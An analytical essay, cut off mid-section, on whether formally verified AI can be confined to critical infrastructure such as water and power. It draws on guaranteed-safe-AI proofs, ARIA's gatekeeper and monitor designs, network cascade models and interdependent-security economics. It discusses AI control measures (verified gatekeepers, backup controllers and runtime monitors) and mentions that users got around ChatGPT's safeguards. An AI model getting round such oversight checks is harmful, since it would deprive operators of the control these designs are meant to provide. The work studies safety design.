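# Can verified AI be confined to critical infrastructure when infrastructures depend on one another?

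## Verified AI for a few critical systems: the proposal and its terms

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, payment systems, telecoms networks and water works. Advanced AI could run parts of them more cheaply than people do, but a mistake could cut a city off from these services. One proposal for getting the benefit without the danger would allow operators to use only verified AI within a defined set of high-stakes systems, called the niche. Verified AI comes with a checkable proof that its behaviour meets a stated safety specification, given a stated model of its surroundings. Everywhere else, people would continue to use general-purpose AI, such as large language models and agents, which can do many tasks but has no such proof.

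The proposal's appeal is practical, because it would not require proofs about chatbots. But a water utility buys electricity, data links and software from companies outside the few verified systems, and those companies will use whatever AI suits them. How much that matters depends on what a proof about an AI system covers.

### What the proof covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that base safety on mathematical guarantees. The paper argues that ordinary testing can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A guarantee needs three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification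 describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least calculates a bound on the chance that it fails to.

In an invented example, a water utility's pumps fill a tank of 10,000 cubic metres that supplies a town. An AI controller sets the pumps once an hour and tries to buy electricity when it is cheap. The safety specification is that the tank must never overflow or fall below 3,000 cubic metres, the reserve the fire brigade needs. The world model consists of four assumptions: the town draws at most 800 cubic metres an hour, the pumps deliver 1,000 cubic metres an hour at full speed, the level sensor is off by at most 200 cubic metres, and the power stays on.

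Suppose one rule limits the AI's control of the pumps. While the sensor reads between 4,000 and 8,000, the AI controls them freely. Below 4,000 the pumps run at full power, and above 8,000 they stop. If the sensor reads 4,000 or more, the tank actually holds at least 3,800, and an hour of the heaviest demand leaves at least 3,000. If it reads less, the pumps supply at least 200 an hour more than the town uses, so the level rises. If the sensor reads 8,000 or less, the tank holds at most 8,200, and an hour of full pumping with no demand brings it to at most 9,200. A tank that starts between 3,000 and 9,200 therefore stays in that range, whatever the AI does.

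The proof did not require anyone to understand the AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues say their framework also works if the AI at its core remains uninterpretable. But every number in the proof came from the world model. A proof's environment assumption is what it takes for granted about the world outside the verified system. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. They grade world models from Level 0, where the assumptions are unstated in the training data, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. They also grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. At Level 8, engineers can tell after a finite number of checks how much they have left unchecked; at Level 9, they have a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; at Level 10, the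 proof is also short enough for people to read.

One system can mix grades. Engineers might model a pump's hydraulics very strictly and the townspeople loosely, because nobody can model people exactly. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing down a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every one of them. The 800-cubic-metre ceiling on demand is a crude example.

They also show how to discount a proof for an imperfect model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies believing that the system will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The pump controller takes one step an hour, or 8,760 a year. Over a year, the same proof guarantees safety with a probability of about 92 per cent if ε is one in 100,000, and about 42 per cent if ε is one in 10,000.

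### From gatekeepers to resilience

The British government has funded the idea through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of ARIA's programme of that name, Dalrymple (2024) proposed building rules like the pump rule for systems far too complicated for a short hand-written proof, and called the result a gatekeeper. In this proposal, general-purpose AI models help human experts write a safety specification and a mathematical model of, say, a power grid, and humans audit every change. Other AI models search for a proof that a controller meets the specification, while a third process retrains the controller to make it easier to prove things about. A small, verified proof-checking program then accepts or rejects the proof, and only a controller that passes goes into service. One sample specification requires a probability of less than one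 in 10,000 that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

Checking can continue afterwards. In one design that Dalrymple cites, software certifies before each action that a backup controller could still return the system to a safe state. If the certification fails or comes too late, the backup takes over. A separate monitor compares incoming data with the world model to detect when the real surroundings no longer match it.

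Dalrymple proposed to demonstrate all this in at least one narrow field, with grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and 5G networks as candidates. ARIA committed £59 million over four years. Its announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), gave the £7 billion cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 as an indication of the possible savings.

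The demonstrations also had a political purpose. Dalrymple reasoned that if scientists worldwide agreed that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible, the main players might accept a bargain to use superhuman AI only inside such systems until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. He thought the bargain could hold if the wait was under 15 years and the verified systems meanwhile earned more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could.

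In November 2025, after two years of AI progress, ARIA cancelled the competition for an £18 million award to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the capabilities he had meant to pay for to arrive by default. His leading idea for a first demonstration of the new approach was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, and AI was making sophisticated attacks possible for more people.

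By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new thesis. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, she judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. She turned the programme towards societal resilience, which in practice means using AI to build the software and physical systems society relies on to a much higher standard of assurance. The £18 million went into open-source tools for modelling and proof. Cybersecurity comes first, while energy dispatch, telecoms networks and water operations remain listed as possible applications.

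This is a large change for confinement, because the 2024 bargain would have kept the strongest AI inside verified systems everywhere. Without it, the niche proposal has to cope with verified systems working among unverified ones.

### What confinement costs

The economic argument for confining verified AI to a niche is that companies need to pay for it only where a catastrophe is possible, much as they let only a few trusted employees access the bank account. This answers the common objection that a company which pays for expensive safety will lose to one that does not. If verified AI costs k times as much per action as ordinary AI, and a fraction f of all actions needs it, total spending is multiplied by 1 + f(k − 1). With a hundredfold cost on 0.1 per cent of actions, the multiplier is 1.099, or roughly 10 per cent extra.

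The arithmetic is right, but the result is very sensitive to f. If f is 1 per cent of actions, the total cost nearly doubles. And no one can simply choose f. If protecting a critical system also required verifying the AI at four of its suppliers, each taking about as many actions as the system itself, f would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and the extra cost from 10 to about 50 per cent. The low estimate therefore depends on the critical systems being separate from their suppliers. The formula also leaves out fixed costs, such as writing and auditing a world model for each site. Ammann concedes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size, and is counting on AI to change this.

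### Two aims under one name

People who argue for verified AI in infrastructure often switch between two aims. One is to make the AI inside a critical system safe, as the pump rule does by guarding against the controller's own bad judgement. The other is to harden the system against outside AI, whether used by an attacker or acting on its own. In that case, the verified product may contain no AI. Ammann's precedent is seL4, the small verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack by test teams in a US defence research programme, on machines that included a manned helicopter.

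ARIA's programme has shifted considerably from the first aim towards the second. Success at one does little for the other. The pump rule does not protect against an intruder who rewrites the sensor readings, and a firewall will not stop a badly designed controller from draining the tank. A neighbouring system that breaks down by accident is a problem for both aims.

### Nodes, links and cascades

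A node is one system in a web of dependencies, such as a substation, a clearing house or a pumping station. Its neighbours are the systems it depends on and the systems that depend on it. A dependency runs one way. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) draws it as an arrow from the supplier to the user and scores its risk by multiplying the likelihood that a disruption crosses the arrow by the impact if it does. An interdependency runs both ways. Water and electricity are the usual example. In surveys reported in the US Department of Homeland Security's *Sector Resilience Report* (2014), all 134 water treatment plants surveyed depended on electric power, and 82 per cent of the power stations depended on water. Plants volunteered for these surveys, so the percentages may not hold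 for the whole sector.

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, introduced the standard classification of links between infrastructures into four types. Gillette, Fisher and colleagues applied it to water in *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*. A physical link carries a material output, such as the electricity that turns the pumps. A cyber link carries information, such as readings from a remote tank. A geographic link comes from being close together, as when a water main and a telecoms cable share a trench. Logical links are all the others. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) attributes them to human decisions, including those that work through prices. A pump controller set to run when electricity is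 cheap has a logical link to the electricity market, and so to any AI that trades there.

Links also differ in how much slack they have. Electric pumps stop as soon as the power fails, whereas a plant with a large stock of chlorine may keep running through a short interruption in deliveries. Gillette and colleagues call the first kind of link tight and the second loose.

A cascade is a chain in which one system's failure causes another's. In Rome in 2004, a pipe supplying a cooling plant broke and flooded a major telecoms site, and the water kept the backup generators from starting. Stergiopoulos and colleagues report that the airport closed check-in, banks and post offices suffered delays, and the telecoms failure left the city's power distributor unable to monitor or control its network remotely.

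### Three ways in

The four types describe the links between systems, but how a failure travels through those links matters more to someone who relies on a proof. A failure can take three routes, and each makes a different part of the water utility's world model false.

Loss of service is the simplest way a dependency can fail. If the power goes out, the pumps stop and the listed assumption that power stays on no longer holds. At 800 cubic metres an hour, a tank at its minimum of 3,000 cubic metres empties in under four hours, and one holding 9,200 lasts eleven and a half. Utilities have long prepared for this. In the DHS surveys, 87 per cent of water plants had backup power, and generators typically limited the loss of operations to a third or less for seven days without refuelling. Plants without backup lost all operations.

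With bad input, the neighbour keeps working but sends wrong data, commands or software. Suppose the company that runs the utility's sensor link installs an update, perhaps one written by a general-purpose AI agent, and the reading freezes at 6,000. The AI treats the tank as full enough and waits for cheaper electricity. The real level drops by up to 800 an hour, through the fire reserve and towards empty, but the rule never switches the pumps on because the reading never falls below 4,000. Based on the readings it received, the controller has followed its specification throughout. The false entry this time is the one about the sensor, and there may be no alarm. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how frontier AI changes security risk in critical infrastructure, upstream data, models and software supply chains are becoming the main ways for attackers to get in.

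A shared cause is harder to see in advance, and it undermines the usual remedy for the other two, which is a backup such as a second sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if each sensor fails at most once in n readings and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is at most 1/n². With n at 1,000, that is one in a million. If both sensors run the same supplier's software, or the same AI model interprets both signals, the chance can rise back to one in a thousand. A shared cause can also affect more than one sector. A power distributor that relies on the same model or cloud service may fail in the same hour as the sensors, when the utility most needs a working sensor. *SoK* treats exposure to common models and shared cloud services as a central problem for governments to solve together.

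Whether the niche can work therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether critical systems are separable enough from their surroundings that somebody could draw a boundary few of these failures would cross. The second is whether a proof about one node, such as the pump controller, still protects the town from anything when failures do cross that boundary.

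## Network models of failures spreading between infrastructures

Whether anyone could draw a boundary around the critical systems depends partly on how far damage spreads between two networks that rely on each other. Researchers study this with models because they can't cause a national blackout as an experiment. Physicists represent each infrastructure as a set of nodes and links, remove some of the nodes, apply a rule for how failures spread and count what still works. Engineers who simulate the flow of electricity have done the same exercise and often reached the opposite answer. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a node does when it loses a neighbour it relies on.

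### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) introduced the model that started this line of work. The model has two networks, such as a power grid and a communications network, with equal numbers of nodes. Each power station depends on one communications node for control signals, and that node depends on the same station for electricity. Within each network, nodes are linked at random. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network. Smaller clusters are treated as failed because they are cut off from the bulk of the system.

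A cascade begins when some power stations fail at random and their communications partners fail with them. The grid breaks into pieces, and every station outside the largest piece stops working, along with its partner. The communications network then breaks up too, but along different lines because its links do not follow the grid's. Nodes outside its largest piece fail and bring down stations that had survived until then. Failures pass back and forth between the networks until only the mutually connected core remains, which is the set of nodes that are in the largest cluster of both networks at once.

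Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the share still working when the cascade ends. For a single random network, P = p(1 − e^(−kP)). The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link into the working cluster. For the coupled pair, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to P = p(1 − e^(−kP))², because each node needs such a link in both networks.

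The square changes how the system collapses. When P is small, the single-network expression is close to pkP, so a tiny working cluster can sustain itself when pk is just above 1. The squared expression is close to pk²P², which is less than P once P is small enough. A small cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and the pair of networks keeps either a large working cluster or none.

With four links per node, a single network keeps a working cluster until random failures have removed 75 per cent of its nodes, and the cluster shrinks smoothly as they fail. The coupled pair collapses when p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failures, falls to 2.4554/k, where k is the number of links per node. With four links, that happens after the loss of about 39 per cent of the nodes. Just before the collapse, the working cluster contains 1.2564/k of all nodes, or 31 per cent, and just after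 it no nodes work.

The equations also show how a collapse unfolds. Suppose 40 per cent of the stations fail, slightly more than the pair can withstand. A grid on its own would still have 53 per cent of its nodes working. In the pair, the working share after each round is 53, 43, 39, 36, 34, 33, 31, 30 and 28 per cent. For several rounds the losses are under two points each, and an observer might think the worst was over. The share then falls to 27, 25, 22, 18 and 11 per cent, and reaches zero in the fifteenth round. If only 35 per cent of the stations had failed, the cascade would have stopped with 46 per cent of the nodes still working. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small intervention during the slow middle stretch might be enough to halt the cascade.

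Coupling also reverses the effect of hubs on resilience to random failures. A single network survives random failures better if it has a few hubs with very many links, because the hubs hold it together. In the coupled model, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does. Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupled networks are more fragile when links are distributed more unequally among their nodes.

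### Partial dependence and distance

Real utilities depend on one another only partly. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models this by making only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on a node in the other. The rest, called autonomous nodes, are self-sufficient. The networks still collapse abruptly when most nodes are dependent, but they decline gradually when few are, even though failures pass back and forth between them in both cases.

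*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (Bashan, Berezin and colleagues, 2012) gives a threshold for two random networks that suffer equal damage. They collapse abruptly only if the share of nodes that depend on the other network exceeds 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the damage strikes only one network, the threshold rises to about 60 per cent.

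These figures leave out geography. Power lines and cables mostly join places that are near each other, so Bashan and colleagues repeated the calculation with lattices, in which each node has links only to the four beside it. A single lattice breaks up after 41 per cent of its nodes fail at random, while two fully dependent lattices collapse after each loses 17 per cent. More seriously, there was no longer a safe level of dependence, because any dependence between two lattices, however slight, made the collapse abrupt.

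Bashan and colleagues let a node depend on a partner anywhere on the other map. This assumption matters because, according to *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (2012), the decline is gradual if partners lie within about eight lattice spacings of each other and abrupt if they can be farther apart. A pumping station that takes power from the nearest substation has a short dependency, but running its control software in a distant data centre adds a long one.

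*Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, describes laboratory experiments in which coupled superconducting layers underwent the abrupt transition that the theory's equations predict. The experiments confirm that mutual dependence can produce such a jump in a physical system, but they do not show whether power grids and telecoms networks depend on each other in the way the model assumes.

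### How much self-sufficiency prevents a collapse

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, calculated how many nodes need a backup to prevent abrupt collapse. A reinforced node has an alternative resource, such as a local generator or a satellite link, and keeps the whole cluster around it running when that cluster loses contact with the rest of its network. Unlike an autonomous node, it still fails if its partner in the other network fails. For two random networks with full one-to-one dependence, 17.56 per cent of the nodes in each must be reinforced.

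A short derivation shows where the number comes from. Suppose n random networks depend on one another node for node, and let ρ be the share of reinforced nodes in each. A node works only if, in every one of the n networks, its counterpart survived the damage and has either a backup of its own or a link to something that works. The working share then satisfies P = pⁿ[1 − (1 − ρ)e^(−kP)]ⁿ. An abrupt drop occurs where two solutions of this equation merge and vanish. With y written for kP, that requires e^y = (1 − ρ)(1 + ny). Now, the ratio e^y/(1 + ny) is never smaller than e^(1−1/n)/n, its value at y = 1 − 1/n. If 1 − ρ lies below that minimum, no solution exists and the drop cannot happen. The critical share of reinforced nodes is therefore

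ρ = 1 − e^(1−1/n)/n.

For two networks this gives 1 − e^(1/2)/2, or 17.56 per cent. Adding links lets the networks withstand more damage but does not change the share of nodes that need a backup.

With more networks the requirement rises, to 35 per cent for three, 47 per cent for four and about 55 per cent for five. A niche made up of power, payments, telecoms, water and laboratories would have five networks. The formula assumes that every node in each network needs its counterparts in the others, that the dependencies among the networks form a tree-like pattern, and that all five have the same average number of links. Power stations don't need laboratories to run, so the 55 per cent figure illustrates how the burden grows but should not serve as a target for a real niche.

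Yuan and colleagues calculated the two-network figure for nodes removed at random from both networks and backups placed at random. The figure also varies with the share of dependent nodes and the structure of the networks. If only 80 per cent of the nodes are dependent, their equations put the critical share at about 7 per cent for networks with four links per node. For two networks with a few large hubs, it was 8.6 per cent in one example but can reach 28.2 per cent when nearly every node has just two links. When they coupled a map of the US power grid to an artificial hub-dominated network, with 65 per cent of nodes dependent, 2 per cent was enough. They note that the model covers only structural failures, not overloads.

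Reinforcing 17.56 per cent of the nodes prevents a sudden collapse, but most of the pairs can still fail. Suppose random damage destroys 40 per cent of the pairs in two networks with four links per node. With the reinforced nodes, 44 per cent of the pairs still work at the end, whereas none would without them. If the damage destroys half the pairs, only an eighth still work even with reinforcement, and a town that depends on the rest would hardly notice the improvement.

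### Choosing which nodes to free

Placing backups at random wastes much of the money spent on them. *Towards designing robust coupled networks* (Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of choosing the autonomous nodes. In two random networks with four links per node, about 40 per cent of nodes had to be autonomous to avoid an abrupt collapse if they were chosen at random. Choosing the nodes with the most links reduced this to about 10 per cent. With a tenth of the nodes autonomous, the pair fell apart after random failures of roughly 45 per cent if the autonomous nodes were chosen at random, and 65 per cent if they were the nodes with the most links.

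Schneider and colleagues' best general criterion for choosing which nodes to protect was betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. In a network of loosely joined districts, the nodes with the highest betweenness are the bridges between districts, and these nodes may have few links. They also found that it matters which network is protected. If failures start in the communications network, making its hubs independent of the power grid barely helps, because a random failure can hit a hub even if it has its own power supply. Making the power grid's hubs independent of communications helps much more, because those hubs fail only when the communications nodes they depend on fail.

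One test of the method used a map of Italy, where the 2003 blackout had spread between the power grid and its communications network. The map had 39 communications servers and 310 power nodes, and each server depended on the nearest power station. When 14 servers failed at random, damage spread widely. Giving independent power to the four servers with the highest betweenness noticeably lowered the chance that any given node would fail.

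This is encouraging for the niche proposal, which also aims to protect the whole system through care at a few points. But the Italian exercise used the connectivity rule of Buldyrev and colleagues, under which a power station fails as soon as its server fails. Schneider and colleagues left geographically embedded networks as an open question.

### What changes when electricity obeys physics

In a connectivity model, failures spread from a node to those next to it. When a power line fails, however, its current spreads over every remaining route according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. *Do topological models provide good information about vulnerability in electric power networks?* (2010) gives an example in which a node between two others fails. If its load simply passed to its neighbours, both would have to carry more, but under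 Kirchhoff's laws one of them ends up with no power flow.

Distance therefore offers less protection than it seems to. *Cascading Failures in Interconnected Power-to-Water Networks* (Pournaras, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) simulates a power grid and the water network whose pumps and valves it powers, with a separate flow model for each. In the simulations, failures in distant power lines caused severe water shortages, especially when the grid was heavily loaded. A boundary drawn around a water utility and its local substation would have left out the power lines that caused the shortages.

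In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) found that modeling the physics of power flow more realistically makes a single grid look more vulnerable but a coupled one look less so. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, and calculated the flows with a standard linear approximation. On its own, the grid was far more vulnerable than a simple contagion model implied. They then added a communications network, built by copying the grid's layout and rewiring a tenth of the links, and varied the share of grid nodes connected to it.

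In the power-flow versions, a control centre uses the communications network to manage the grid. Every simulated minute, it collects readings from all the nodes it can reach, looks for overloaded lines, calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve them, and sends out the orders. Korkali and colleagues disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random and recorded how often the grid still served at least half its load, using 1,000 random disturbances for each estimate. For comparison, they also ran the connectivity rule, which scores a run by whether more than half the nodes stay connected. The four versions differ in how a failure in one network affects the other.

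| Version | When a node loses power | When a node loses communications | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity rule | Its partner fails | Its partner fails | More large collapses |
| Ideal smart grid | Communications continue on batteries | Not applicable, as batteries keep them running | Fewer large blackouts |
| Non-ideal smart grid | Communications may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand the grid has cut | Equipment runs on without remote control | Fewer large blackouts |
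| Vulnerable smart grid | As in the non-ideal version | Generators and loads at the node shut down at once | More large blackouts |

Full coupling was safest in the ideal and non-ideal versions, while no coupling was safest in the vulnerable version and under the connectivity rule. Korkali and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a communications link in their model helps operators stop a cascade, whereas in the connectivity model it can only transmit one. They also cite work on a model of cascading loads in which an intermediate amount of coupling is best.

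Models that calculate power flows can also show coupling doing great harm. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) reports this result for simulations of random 500-node grids. The model assumes that a power node fails if it loses its control link. Korkali and colleagues consider this an extreme case at odds with industry design standards. Parandehgheibi and colleagues defend the assumption for a grid under stress, because a generator that loses contact with its controller can adjust only a little on its own, and its local protection switches it off when the frequency swings too far. They point to the North American blackout of 2003, when poor monitoring and communication let a local problem grow.

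The two groups agree on the electricity but differ over whether equipment can keep working after it loses its control link. The assumption that it can seems better for a calm grid with modern equipment, but it is less safe during a large disturbance, when the answer matters most. I expect the answer to vary from one substation to the next.

Parandehgheibi and colleagues also showed that better control can contain the damage. Ordinary load shedding, which cut demand without regard to who lost power, could not save their coupled system once the initial failures exceeded about 10 per cent of the network. They then designed a policy that identifies unavoidable failures and cuts demand elsewhere so that every remaining communications node keeps its power. This stopped the cascade in one stage. Protecting those nodes required little extra load shedding, because in their simulations the communications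 equipment drew only a ten-thousandth of the total load.

Valdez and colleagues, several of whom helped build the theory, write that such models show how a system could behave but do not precisely predict how a particular one will. A threshold of 39 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much damage a real country could take.

### Models on measured and realistic maps

Two models from 2026 settle part of the argument. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, replaced the random networks with a measured map of Europe. The map contains 20,085 high-voltage substations and 552 buildings that house 275 internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another. They treated the three substations nearest each building as its likely power suppliers, then removed the 5 per cent of substations that lie on the largest number of shortest paths through the grid.

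This directly cut power to 0.1 per cent of exchange sites (counting each exchange once for every building it uses). But it also split the grid into 646 islands, and the total loss depended on which islands could keep supplying power. If only the largest survives, as in the connectivity models, 51.7 per cent of exchange sites lose power. If every island with enough controllable generating capacity to meet its demand survives, 14.6 per cent lose power, or 8.8 per cent if islands may also shed half their load.

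Past grid separations support both rules. Italy in 2003 and the Iberian Peninsula in 2025 separated from the continental grid and blacked out, as the largest-island rule implies. When the continental grid split into three in 2006, all three parts kept power. The capacity rule correctly predicts the 2006 outcome but not Italy's, because Italy had enough power stations on paper but they were generating only 75 per cent of its demand when it separated. The physicists' harshest assumption, that a piece cut off from the main cluster fails, is therefore sometimes accurate. Whether it is accurate on a given day depends on which plants are running, which a map of the network doesn't show.

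Shreedhar and colleagues also model how the cascade unfolds over time, which the connectivity models do not. A building that loses mains power goes offline only when its own backup runs out. If every site has 12 hours of fuel, the industry's minimum standard, nothing goes offline for 12 hours, and then the full 51.7 per cent does. If half the sites have only 15 minutes of battery power, a two-hour outage takes about 26 per cent offline. In these results, whether a node is self-sufficient depends on how long its backup lasts compared with the blackout.

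Their map complicates the advice about which nodes to protect, since the critical nodes change with the event. Against an attacker who disables ten substations, backing up the grid substations with the highest betweenness achieved nothing, because cascades start at those substations but few exchange buildings draw power from them. Backing up ten substations chosen using the actual dependencies cut the loss from 167 exchange sites to 47. When a set chosen for one kind of threat was used against another, it gave between 0 and 72 per cent of the protection of a set chosen for the second threat. Anyone choosing the members of a niche would face the same difficulty.

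The study leaves out power flows and line limits within the islands. It also models failures spreading only from the grid to the internet, so it cannot show whether losing the exchanges would make the blackout worse. That feedback is central to Buldyrev's model.

*Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (Graham, Webster and colleagues, 2026) models a communications network laid over a standard test grid with 107 substations, with dependencies in both directions. The simulations destroyed between 15 and 35 per cent of the substations, in clusters, as a storm might. Every cascade ended within three steps and affected 18 to 25 further components out of 446. In the worst scenario, the storm itself knocked out 158 components and the cascade affected 21 more, leaving the system at about 60 per cent of full operation.

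Failures spread less in the test system than in the coupled random networks of Buldyrev and colleagues because many of its components have alternatives. Its communications network, for instance, has redundant paths to two control centres, whereas every node in Buldyrev and colleagues' model has exactly one partner and no substitute. Graham and colleagues warn that the three-step limit is specific to their benchmark. Their model uses logical rules and does not calculate overloads, so it could miss the long-distance failures that Korkali and colleagues describe. Still, short cascades are consistent with outage records, in which long chains across sectors are rare.

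Together, the newer models suggest that the runaway collapse in the 2009 theory is a special case that arises when dependence is mutual and there are no substitutes or backup. But they do not suggest that the systems are separable, since in the European map nearly all the damage reached sites whose own substations were untouched.

### Where a proof would enter

None of these models has a variable for the quality of a node's decisions. A node is up, down or, in Graham and colleagues' model, degraded. When the electricity fails, a verified pump controller stops at the same moment as an unverified one.

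Verified controllers could still reduce the initial damage by preventing any failures that bad control decisions would have caused. Near a threshold, even a small reduction can matter a great deal. In the coupled pair with four links per node, 46 per cent of the nodes still work after damage of 35 per cent, but none do after damage of 40 per cent. Verification could also help in the smart grids of Korkali and colleagues, where coupling helps only if the control centre calculates the right cuts every minute. A verified controller could guarantee that calculation, but not the accuracy of the readings it uses. The models also assume accurate readings, since no node in them keeps running while sending false data.

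The nodes that stop a cascade do so because they have batteries, fuel, storage or a second supplier. A proof provides none of these, but it can stop an AI from wasting them. For example, the pump rule keeps the fire reserve in the town's tank, which is enough for nearly four hours. Without the rule, a controller waiting for cheap electricity might have let the tank run almost dry on the evening of a blackout. The Spanish grid was down for 16 hours in April 2025. In an outage that long, the town could need 12,800 cubic metres of water, at 800 cubic metres an hour, but the tank holds only 10,000.

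## What verifying one system is worth when its neighbours are unverified

An economic model of shared risk measures how well each node is run, which the network models do not. Kunreuther and Heal asked in *Interdependent Security* (2002, published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003) whether a firm has enough reason to pay for protection when part of its risk comes from other firms. Their main example is an airline that can screen the bags its own passengers check in but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 travelled in a bag from Malta that changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it.

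A water utility is in a similar position. Suppose it fails through its own fault in a given year with probability p, and each of its n neighbours passes a failure on to it with probability q. If these events are independent, the utility gets through the year with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ. Verification that worked perfectly would set p to zero, so the risk of failure would fall by

p(1 − q)ⁿ.

The factor (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that no neighbour passes on a failure in a given year. If any neighbour does, the utility goes down with or without the proof. Kunreuther and Heal derive this expression for a computer network in which one infected machine can infect all the others. The illustrative figures below use p = 2 per cent and ten neighbours.

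| Chance that each neighbour passes on a failure (q) | Risk if the utility is unverified | Risk if it is verified | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41.3% | 40.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 9.6% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 67% |

In Kunreuther and Heal's computer example, q is never larger than p. In the top row it is larger, because a supplier using unverified AI may well be less reliable than a carefully run water utility.

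Isolation here means anything that lowers q, such as a firewall or a spare fuel tank. Verification and isolation each make the other more valuable. Cutting q from 5 to 0.1 per cent makes an unverified utility about 14 times less likely to fail, and a verified one about 40 times less likely. But isolation reduces the risk more than verification does in this example, so a utility that could do only one of the two should isolate itself first. Isolation also has a drawback, because connections let systems help one another. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, a well-designed communications link made large blackouts rarer.

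Neighbours also rarely have the same q. If nine of the ten have a q of 0.1 per cent and the tenth has 5 per cent, the verified utility's risk is 5.9 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent if the tenth were as well isolated as the others.

### Who gains from the protection

A verified system also stops passing on failures that it would have caused itself, and its neighbours get that benefit without paying for it. In one of Kunreuther and Heal's examples, each of two airlines has a 20 per cent chance of a loss from its own unscreened bags and a 10 per cent chance of one from the other's. A loss costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline does not screen, screening saves an airline only 180 on average, so it declines, even though screening would also save the other airline 80. If the other airline does screen, screening saves 200 and is worth paying for. The airlines can therefore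 settle into either both screening or neither screening.

Unprotected neighbours reduce the value of protection more when a single failure can harm many others. A bomb explodes once, so a dangerous bag threatens at most one other airline. With ten airlines and the same figures, screening is worth up to 180.9 to each of them even if nobody else screens. A computer virus can reach every machine on the network. On the same figures, protection is worth only 77.5 to each of ten computer owners if none of the others is protected, and its value approaches zero as the network grows. A regional power cut or a faulty software update is more like the virus, because it can hit every customer at once.

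Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could help by requiring its members to refuse bags from airlines that do not screen them. Operators of critical systems could adopt the same rule for suppliers, though they would lose any supplier that refused to comply.

### When neighbours fail together

The formula assumes that neighbours fail independently, which is false if their failures share a cause. Two backup suppliers that each fail 5 per cent of the time fail together 0.25 per cent of the time if they are independent, but up to 5 per cent if both rely on the same AI model. Even if only a tenth of each supplier's failures come from a cause that hits both, they fail together about 0.7 per cent of the time, nearly three times the independent figure. How much the errors of different AI models overlap has to be measured by experiment.

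When neighbours are not backups for one another, a shared cause of failure makes trouble less frequent but can make it more severe. If the ten neighbours in the top row of the table always failed together, the utility would face trouble from them in 5 per cent of years instead of 40 per cent. In Kunreuther and Heal's model this is an improvement, because they assume that several failures at once do no more damage than one. The assumption suits an aeroplane, which a single bomb can destroy. But a water utility can often survive the loss of its data link if it has power, and the loss of power if it can telephone for fuel. If the same fault stops the power, the data link and the fuel company's ordering system, the utility loses these ways of coping, and so may every other utility in the region.

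### What a proof takes for granted

Setting p to zero was optimistic, because a proof covers the utility only while its assumptions about the environment hold. Engineers handle this with assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that a component meets a guarantee if its surroundings satisfy an assumption, then check that the surroundings do.

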